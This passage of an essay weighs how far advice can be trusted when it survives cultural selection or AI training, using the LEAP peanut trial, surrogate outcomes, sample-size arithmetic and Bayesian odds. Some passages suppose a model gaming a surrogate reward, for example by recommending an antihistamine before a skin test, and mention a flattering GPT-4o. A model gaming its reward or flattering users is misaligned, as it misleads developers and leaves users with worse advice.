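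*ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (Pye, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that can draw on American users' medical records to tailor its answers. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of users outside the EU, Switzerland and the UK. Using such records to calculate rewards would be a different purpose, and people might reasonably refuse it. LEAP had approval from an ethics committee and written consent from every family. In the peanut case, the relevant record also belongs to a child who never used the chatbot. If only some families agree, they may be unusually careful or worried, so their results may not apply to everyone else.

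The developer would also need to know what people did with the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the Kenyan tool's most serious alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. If a patient gets worse after a clinician ignores an alert, a reward based only on the patient's outcome would penalise the advice even though the clinician didn't follow it.

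People's reasons for abandoning advice can also be related to the outcome. In LEAP, nine children assigned to eat peanut later stopped, and six of them were allergic to it at age five. Stopping may have allowed the allergy to develop, or the children may have stopped because they were already reacting.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what would have happened to the same child on the other diet. In LEAP, about 17 of every 100 babies who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with about three of every 100 who ate it. Avoidance probably caused about 14 of those 17 allergies. Because nobody can tell which 14, a developer who wants to reward the right answer has to compare groups of children.

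### How many people a comparison needs

The size of the groups depends mainly on how much the two answers differ in their effects. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people suffer some harm after one answer and *p*₂ after the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

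people. If better advice lowers a five-year harm from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.000004, or about 73,000.

| Harm after one answer | Harm after the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 3.2% | 70 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.9% | 300,000 |

The top row uses LEAP's totals. Peanuts have such a large effect on high-risk babies that a small trial can detect it. The bottom row is the same as the third, except that only half the people follow the better advice. This halves the average benefit and roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

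The developer of a popular chatbot has enough users to randomly give one of two answers to each of 146,000 people who ask a common question. Finding out how those people are doing five years later would be harder. The comparison would also cover only one question, and training needs rewards for answers to a great many.

Using smaller groups would make the reward unreliable. With 1,000 people in each group, we would expect 20 harms after the worse answer and 18 after the better one, but chance variation is much larger than this difference of two. About one time in three, more harms would follow the better answer, and training would favour the worse one.

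### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers often avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner, called a surrogate outcome. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because counting deaths would take years longer.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received should tell us nothing more about the final outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then

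P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

So two patients whose tumours have shrunk equally should have the same chance of survival, whichever drug they took. A drug that shrinks tumours but also damages the heart fails this test.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a surrogate that failed. Many patients have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing them with drugs would prevent sudden death. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so by the surrogate measure the treatment was already working. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to the drugs encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing such heartbeats doesn't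 improve survival and can increase mortality. The drugs evidently affected survival in some other way, which the researchers couldn't identify. A model rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have learned to recommend these drugs.

One remedy is to combine several early measurements, in the hope that together they capture more of the treatment's effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses older records to predict the final outcome from all of them. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.25 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points.

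The method depends on three assumptions. Who gets the treatment must be effectively random once we account for people's starting characteristics. The early measurements must meet Prentice's criterion. And the link between early and final outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Smaller classes could break the second assumption by improving skills that the tests don't measure.

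Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of data on its participants. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Their estimate, based on employment, earnings and welfare payments over the first year and a half, came close to the true effect on employment. They could check it only because the nine years of data already existed. They point out that the Prentice assumption can't be tested without such data.

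A surrogate can mislead even if a treatment's whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens when something unmeasured influences both the early and the final outcome. For example, people who walk more live longer partly because illness makes walking difficult. If an assistant persuades its users to walk more, an estimate based on old records will therefore overstate how much longer they will live. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the final outcome worse.

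### How often early results mislead

Internet companies have a lot of experience with this problem, since they want to keep users for years but typically run experiments lasting three days to three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from such companies. The participants thought that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

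This is the best evidence that early rewards have some use, but it concerns business results, and two months is still short. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, because companies run few long experiments and are selective about which ones they continue.

The exceptions they list are worrying for advice, because several involve the quality of what people see. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they at first spent less time on the site, and after a year they spent more. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that changes to a chatbot may pose a similar problem. An answer could please someone today but slowly lead her to see that the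 chatbot is unreliable.

They also warn that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team starts aiming at it. Past experiments may show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60.

### A surrogate for advice

The skin test in LEAP is a promising surrogate for the final result. By the age of 12 months, it showed a significant difference between the groups, in the same direction as the final result. The babies had joined at between four and ten months, so a developer would have waited less than a year for it. Blood levels of the antibody involved in allergic reactions were less clear, because they rose in both groups over time.

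In 2010, however, nobody could have known that the skin test was a better guide than the count of adverse events, which favored the opposite advice. We know now because Du Toit and colleagues followed the children to age five. At least one long study should validate a surrogate for any kind of advice, and preferably several on closely related advice. A surrogate that works for advice about peanuts, such as the skin test, may not work for advice about milk, let alone sleep or debt.

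A surrogate also has to measure something the model can't change just by how it writes. A mother's confidence in the advice would be a poor surrogate, because a persuasive answer raises it whether or not the advice is good. Having a nurse measure the skin reaction without seeing the conversation avoids that problem, much as simulated hindsight does for a television's features.

The hardest requirement is that the surrogate remain accurate after training has used it as a reward. A model could, for example, learn to recommend an antihistamine before the skin test, which would improve the reading while the allergy developed as before. So a developer would have to keep following some users to the final outcome to check that the surrogate still predicts it.

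### Trials of what AI does to people

Researchers have begun to measure the effects of AI use in randomised trials, but mostly over short periods. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), by Liu and others, found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The pupils, tutors and measures differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a developer can't assume its tutor helps. Neither figure measures what the students will remember in five years.

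The Kenyan trial is one of the first to test whether generative AI improves results for patients, according to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre. It enrolled 9,691 people at 16 clinics and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool. Expert reviewers examined 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain it.

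We can't conclude that the experts' approval was misplaced. With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect a fall from 2.0 to about 1.3 percent, but not a much smaller one. Some benefits would also come too late to be counted in a 14-day measure. Michigan Public describes a clinician who, prompted by the tool, noticed a baby's heart murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If treatment gives that child a longer life, most of the benefit will come after those 14 days.

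*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a four-week pilot trial with 45 kidney patients on dialysis, whose diet and medication matter for years. The trial measured how much more information patients felt they needed. Patients whose chatbot had their clinical details reported less need than those with a general chatbot, but neither result comparing the personalised chatbot with ordinary care was statistically significant. Hwang and Lee leave long-term clinical outcomes to a larger trial.

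Researchers have a reason besides cost for measuring immediate results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that these are easier to attribute to the AI than death rates, which matter more but depend on many other things.

These trials were all designed to evaluate a tool, and they produce an average for each group. A developer could use that average to decide whether to keep a version of a model, but it doesn't show which of the thousands of answers helped, so it is a poor reward for any single answer.

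### Whether long-term outcomes are really absent

Long-term outcomes may be almost entirely absent from training. A medical system called CLR-voyance is a useful test of this claim, because its rewards come from what later happened in hospital. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) cut each record of a real hospital stay at a random point. A language model that could see the whole record wrote a question about the patient and a list of criteria for a good answer, based on what followed. The model in training saw only the earlier part and was rewarded according to how many criteria its answer met.

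Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing and a model is asked whether to change the dose of an antibiotic. If the doctors later lowered the dose, an answer that recommends lowering it will score well. The reward mostly measures agreement with what the doctors did next. Nobody followed the model's advice. If the doctors made a mistake, the model could score well by repeating it.

A longer-term outcome does affect training here, but only through the choice of cases. Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the model would learn from successful care. This filter is crude, because a patient may stay well after poor treatment or die despite excellent treatment. It also removes the cases that could show which decisions did harm.

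Outside language models, developers can train directly on results that take more than a year. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a business's customer-targeting policy based on 18 months of actual revenue with one based on a surrogate index. Policies based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. But companies record revenue automatically, and no similar record exists of whether a chatbot's users stayed healthy.

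Training for general assistants probably almost never directly rewards consequences that take years to appear. Published methods mostly use rewards that arrive within seconds or hours, and the obstacles to using slower ones explain why a developer would prefer them. However, companies disclose only part of how they train their models, and one that used customers' later health records might have commercial reasons not to say so, so the lack of a published example would be weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

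### Slow routes back to the developer

Long-term results also reach models through people, so it is wrong to say that they hardly reach training as a whole. The LEAP peanut allergy trial changed what doctors write and recommend, which affects the text models learn from, the opinions of medical raters and the rules in scoring guides. A developer today can therefore teach a model what LEAP found without waiting five years for results.

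This route is slow and incomplete. Somebody has to suspect a problem, pay for a study and wait for the result. Even then, older advice remains in circulation, and GPT-5 sometimes favors outdated guidelines. A study also tests a practice rather than a model's description of it. McCarthy's guide warns parents that whole peanuts can choke a baby and that babies with severe eczema need testing before they try peanuts. If a model recommended early peanuts but left out those warnings, LEAP's results would not show that its answer was safe.

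Incident reports can be faster. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital, with more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide in his blood. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. Publicity about the case may have led developers to correct it, or newer models may be more accurate about chemistry.

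Doctors could trace that poisoning to its source because it was severe, rare and recent. Many children have peanut allergies, and a child's parents may not remember what a chatbot told them four years earlier. A lawsuit could force a developer to change how its model answers, but the family would have to show that the advice caused the allergy, which even LEAP couldn't show for any individual child. Regulators can act on statistics without individual proof, but for a harm this slow they would have to wait for somebody to collect the data.

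## How much trust each kind of selection supports

A mother who needs advice now can't wait for somebody to collect those data. But she can treat the fact that a piece of advice has survived, whether in a village or in training, as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often helpful advice survives than harmful advice does. By Bayes' rule,

odds that advice is helpful, given that it survived = odds beforehand × P(survives given helpful) / P(survives given harmful)

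If helpful and harmful advice survive equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The cases below illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, and each starts from even odds.

| Invented case | Survives if good | Survives if bad | Ratio | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A custom that households kept | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 67% |
| An answer that raters approved | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 52% |
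| A proof that passed a strict checker | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 99% |

For the proof, "good" means only that it is correct.

The 52 percent means that approval adds little to whatever reason there already was to believe the answer, not that AI advice is a coin toss. If the model has learned from good medical writing and its answer was already 90 percent likely to be helpful, approval raises that to about 91 percent. Rejecting more answers doesn't by itself make approval stronger evidence. If raters rejected 92 percent of helpful answers and 92.5 percent of harmful ones, the ratio between the two approval rates would be the same.

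The custom's 67 percent is an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose half of all harmful customs make people ill within days, and 10 percent of these survive. The other half do their damage over decades, and 70 percent survive. Overall, 40 percent survive, as in the table. For quick harms alone, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, which gives 89 percent. For slow harms, it is 0.8/0.7, which gives 53 percent, so the custom is hardly better supported than the answer the raters liked.

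A learner also receives roughly the same custom that earlier households kept, whereas a model usually writes a new answer to each question. Raters approved different answers, given to other people. Similarly, the 99 percent applies to a proof that has itself passed the checker. An unchecked proof deserves less trust, even if the model that wrote it trained on a million checked ones.

### Useless practices also survive

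Among the Yi of Sichuan, China, a diviner drops an egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, report that a doubtful client then asks a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the sign is bad, the client starts again, and continues until he gets a good one. Unless the cracks have something to do with the illness, a useful sacrifice is as likely to pass this test as a useless one, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1 no matter how many times the test is repeated.

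The 47 Yi adults Hong and Henrich asked thought, on average, that divination and magic work 64 percent of the time. Indifference to accuracy doesn't explain this estimate. *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, a later study by the same researchers, found that clients were often sceptical and put considerable weight on accuracy.

Hong and Henrich simulated how such beliefs last. In their simulation, a practice succeeds one time in ten, and success is worth five times what the practice costs. People lose on average by using it, but anyone who thinks it works more than 20 percent of the time will use it. If people keep quiet about 60 percent of the failures, one of the rates in the simulation, a hundred attempts produce reports of 10 successes and 36 failures. About 22 percent of the reports are then successes, just enough to keep people using the practice. Strong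 intuitions can have a similar effect. In one run with no hidden failures, the average estimate settled at 34 percent because each generation started with the same intuition that the practice worked.

Some divination may still help for reasons its users don't know. Slate Star Codex retells Henrich's example of the Kantu, rice farmers in Borneo who use bird calls to choose their plots. This makes the choice nearly random, so farmers don't all crowd onto land that happened to do well last year or assume that a plot that has just flooded is safe. The review concludes that we shouldn't be confident of telling important traditions from pointless ones. That is fair, but a tradition's survival alone doesn't show which kind it is either. Where the practice spread is better evidence. It is common among Borneo's farmers of rain-fed rice and rare among foragers and farmers who irrigate, though these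 groups may differ in other ways too.

### Survival may benefit somebody else

A custom can survive because it helps a group, even if it harms some of the people who follow it. Harpine (1993), in *The Appeal to Tradition*, gives the example of fava beans. People in parts of the Mediterranean eat them in huge quantities, though they know the beans cause serious illness in people with a certain inherited trait. Researchers proposed that the habit lasted because the beans also increase resistance to malaria, so populations that ate them did better. Someone who gets ill from the beans still has good reason to refuse them, even if they help everybody else.

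Harpine also points out that peasant customs can be very well adapted to a miserable life. Selection could favour only the variants that peasants were able to try, and they weren't able to try living without oppression. He therefore gives no credit to a tradition that exists only because powerful people imposed it. In *Due Process Traditionalism*, Sunstein (2008) makes the same point about slavery, which can't be justified by the number of people who lived under it.

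So the calculation has to use the chance that a custom survives if it harms the particular person deciding whether to follow it. That chance may be high where others benefit from the harm and can punish disobedience. If it were 0.9, and the chance of survival for a custom that helps her were 0.8, survival would be weak evidence against the custom, lowering the probability that it helps her from 50 to 47 percent.

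### Old customs in new conditions

If a country drains its marshes and gets rid of malaria, fava beans lose their main advantage and still make some people ill. Harpine gives a more painful example from the Betsileo of Madagascar, who hold large feasts for the dead. In the nineteenth century, these feasts were many poor people's only chance to eat meat, and in some regions a committee made sure that nobody contributed more than he could afford. Later the government began taxing the feasts in some areas, and rich families sometimes stopped contributing. The feasts could then leave poor families there hopelessly in debt.

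If there is an even chance that conditions have changed too much for a custom's past survival to be informative, the 67 percent falls to about 58 percent, halfway back to 50 percent. The true figure is lower if the change has turned a benefit into a harm.

Sunstein, a legal scholar who writes about whether American judges should defer to tradition, argues that a long-standing practice supports claims only about the circumstances in which people followed it. He adds that when people start breaking with a tradition, there is a good chance that something relevant has changed. That seems right, though people also abandon customs because they are tedious, and the two-day wait for cassava must be tedious.

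### When direct evidence replaces history

A custom's history can be evidence of whether the custom is good, which is useful when there is no better evidence. But treating that history as settling the matter would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin, because a silly superstition can start a good habit and a careful process can produce bad advice.

Once there is a good trial, the advice's history hardly matters. Suppose a trial favours the advice 95 percent of the time if it is helpful and 5 percent of the time if it is harmful. A favourable result multiplies the odds that the advice is helpful by 19, and an unfavourable one divides them by 19.

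| | History alone | One unfavourable trial | One favourable trial | Two favourable trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 67% | 10% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Approved answer | 52% | 5% | 95% | 99.7% |

The custom starts 15 percentage points ahead, but one favourable trial reduces its lead to two points, and a second nearly eliminates it. After an unfavourable trial, neither piece of advice is worth following, however old or popular it is. For example, once the results of the peanut trial were published, it no longer mattered to parents whether the advice to avoid peanuts had come from grandmothers or a committee.

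However, a trial has to be able to detect the harm. A cook who only boils bitter cassava and sees nobody vomit would see the same result if enough cyanide remained to poison her family slowly. Her trial therefore barely changes the odds of slow poisoning, so the history of the longer method still matters.

A clever argument isn't a real-world test either. Harpine describes how experts on India used a good deal of evidence to argue that it was irrational for Hindus not to eat their cattle. The anthropologist Marvin Harris replied that live cattle eat grass, pull ploughs, and provide milk, fertiliser and fuel, so hungry people would starve sooner if they ate them. Harpine's conclusion that the tradition was right and the experts were wrong is too confident, because Harris's reply is also an argument. But the example shows how easily an outsider's calculation can leave out much of what a practice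 does.

### What custom has in its favour

The history of maize shows how a custom can protect people from a harm that nobody has identified. Maize contains niacin, a vitamin that ordinary cooking doesn't release. Peoples in the Americas cooked maize with wood ash or another alkali, which does release the vitamin. When Europeans adopted the crop without this method, people who lived mainly on maize developed pellagra, a disease that can lead to dementia and death (Levy and Alfano, *Knowledge From Vice*). Many doctors blamed an infection from spoiled maize. The American physician Joseph Goldberger disproved this in 1914, but most of his profession derided his theory, and serious outbreaks continued into the 1940s. Slate Star Codex puts the American toll at three million cases and up to 100,000 deaths.

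A developer writing a scoring guide in 1900 could not have included niacin, since nobody knew about it. But people could avoid copying a household that fell ill without knowing the cause. Illness may not be what spread the method, though, because alkali also loosens the tough skins of the kernels, which gave cooks a more immediate reason to use it.

People also tested such methods as a whole, which matters when one step depends on another. In the nineteenth century, members of the Burke and Wills expedition ran out of food in Australia and copied how the local Yantruwanta people prepared the seeds of a plant called nardoo. They missed one step, roasting the seed cases, and the food depleted their bodies of thiamine, another vitamin, which hastened their deaths. The Yantruwanta's long experience supported only the complete recipe.

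Finally, the people who kept a custom had to live with its results. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval is a safer way to learn than suffering the consequences, since being scolded does much less harm than eating a poisonous mushroom. But approval is reliable only if the person giving it shares the learner's interests. A father who disapproves of his son's planting, for example, will eat less himself if the crop fails. A hired rater has no reason to deceive anyone, but she isn't affected if a stranger's flour spoils because of an answer she approved.

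Philosophers disagree about whether people who follow a custom they can't explain deserve credit for being right. Levy and Alfano think they mostly don't. Copying every step without asking why looks like an intellectual vice, yet it has preserved knowledge that more curious people would have lost. Levy and Alfano see no reason to encourage such copying, because they think people are already deferential enough. Mueller, in *The Transmission of Cumulative Cultural Knowledge*, replies that learners deserve credit if they are sensitive to when copying is the right strategy, for example when finding out alone would be dangerous or expensive.

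For someone deciding what to do, Mueller's condition is the more useful idea, whoever deserves the credit. It supports copying the Tukanoan cook, because her guest can't test for slow poisoning, and experimenting with a way of folding flour sacks, because a mistake wastes one sack. John Stuart Mill, quoted on the University of Notre Dame page, complained that a person who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth". This is also a practical problem, because someone who doesn't know what a rule is for can't easily tell when it has stopped being useful.

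### What training has in its favour

Training signals work much faster than selection among customs. Bad ways of preparing cassava have lasted for centuries in parts of Africa, while OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Developers can also choose the goal. They can write a scoring guide that penalizes harm to young wives, whereas selection may never have favored village customs that avoid such harm.

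Training also uses many signals, and weak evidence can add up. Ten independent signals, each with the approval ratio of 1.07, would together multiply the odds by about 1.9, nearly as much as the custom did.

Raters are rarely independent. Sunstein discusses a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that applies to both raters and villagers. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. That falls to about 2 percent if a shared prejudice makes each person right only 40 percent of the time. If a hundred of them copy the first, the group is no more reliable than she is. Sunstein credits the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule with noticing that this undermines a popular defence of tradition, because people who follow a custom out of trust in the wisdom of the crowd add nothing to that wisdom. Selection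 by outcomes can avoid this objection, since illness can remove a bad method even if nobody thinks about it, but only while some households still do things differently.

The biggest advantage of a model is that people can test it before relying on it. A developer can ask it a thousand questions about food safety whose answers are already known. If it gets 970 right, that is direct evidence of how it will do on similar questions, and the details of its training matter much less. Nobody could test a village's customs this way in advance. But the test is only as good as its answer key, and a key written in 1900 would have listed pellagra as infectious.

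### Three requests

If a proof checker accepts a model's proof of a theorem, the user doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, because the check is direct evidence about that proof. Mathematicians' long-held beliefs are much weaker evidence. The user still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended.

A food rule in pregnancy is different because wrongly ignoring it can do much more harm than needlessly following it. A pregnant woman on Yasawa in Fiji misses a few meals if she avoids moray eel needlessly, but she could harm her baby if she eats a toxic one. If eating a toxic eel is twenty times as bad as needlessly avoiding eel, she should avoid the eel whenever she thinks the rule is more than about 5 percent likely to be helpful. Both the custom's 67 percent and the approved answer's 52 percent are well above that, so she can follow such a rule from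 either source. The difference in trust matters more when a rule would exclude most of her protein.

By the same arithmetic, she would need to be at least 95 percent sure before acting on advice that a food is safe. Neither history justifies that much confidence, though a measurement of the toxin in fish from that reef might. If she moves to another coast, the Yasawa taboos become a weaker guide, and a model that has learned from measurements made there could be a better one. She should ask the model for its source and read that source.

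Both kinds of selection give us the least reason to trust advice on raising a child. Harpine's grandparents, who grew up as peasants in rural Europe, learned the rule of respecting authority, which was sensible when the authorities were powerful and vindictive. A parent deciding how much obedience to demand today won't see the full results for twenty years, and by then society may have changed again. The rule may also have lasted because it suited parents. A model's answer will reflect what raters like to read about parenting. No checker can grade that answer, and people don't even agree on what a good result would be.

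The question is easier when parents can test the advice themselves. They can find out in a couple of weeks whether an earlier bedtime settles their two-year-old, and what they see should outweigh what both her grandmother and the model say. When they can't find out in time, it makes sense to demand more evidence for advice that is hard to undo, such as sending a child to boarding school for years, than for a bedtime change they can reverse the next evening.
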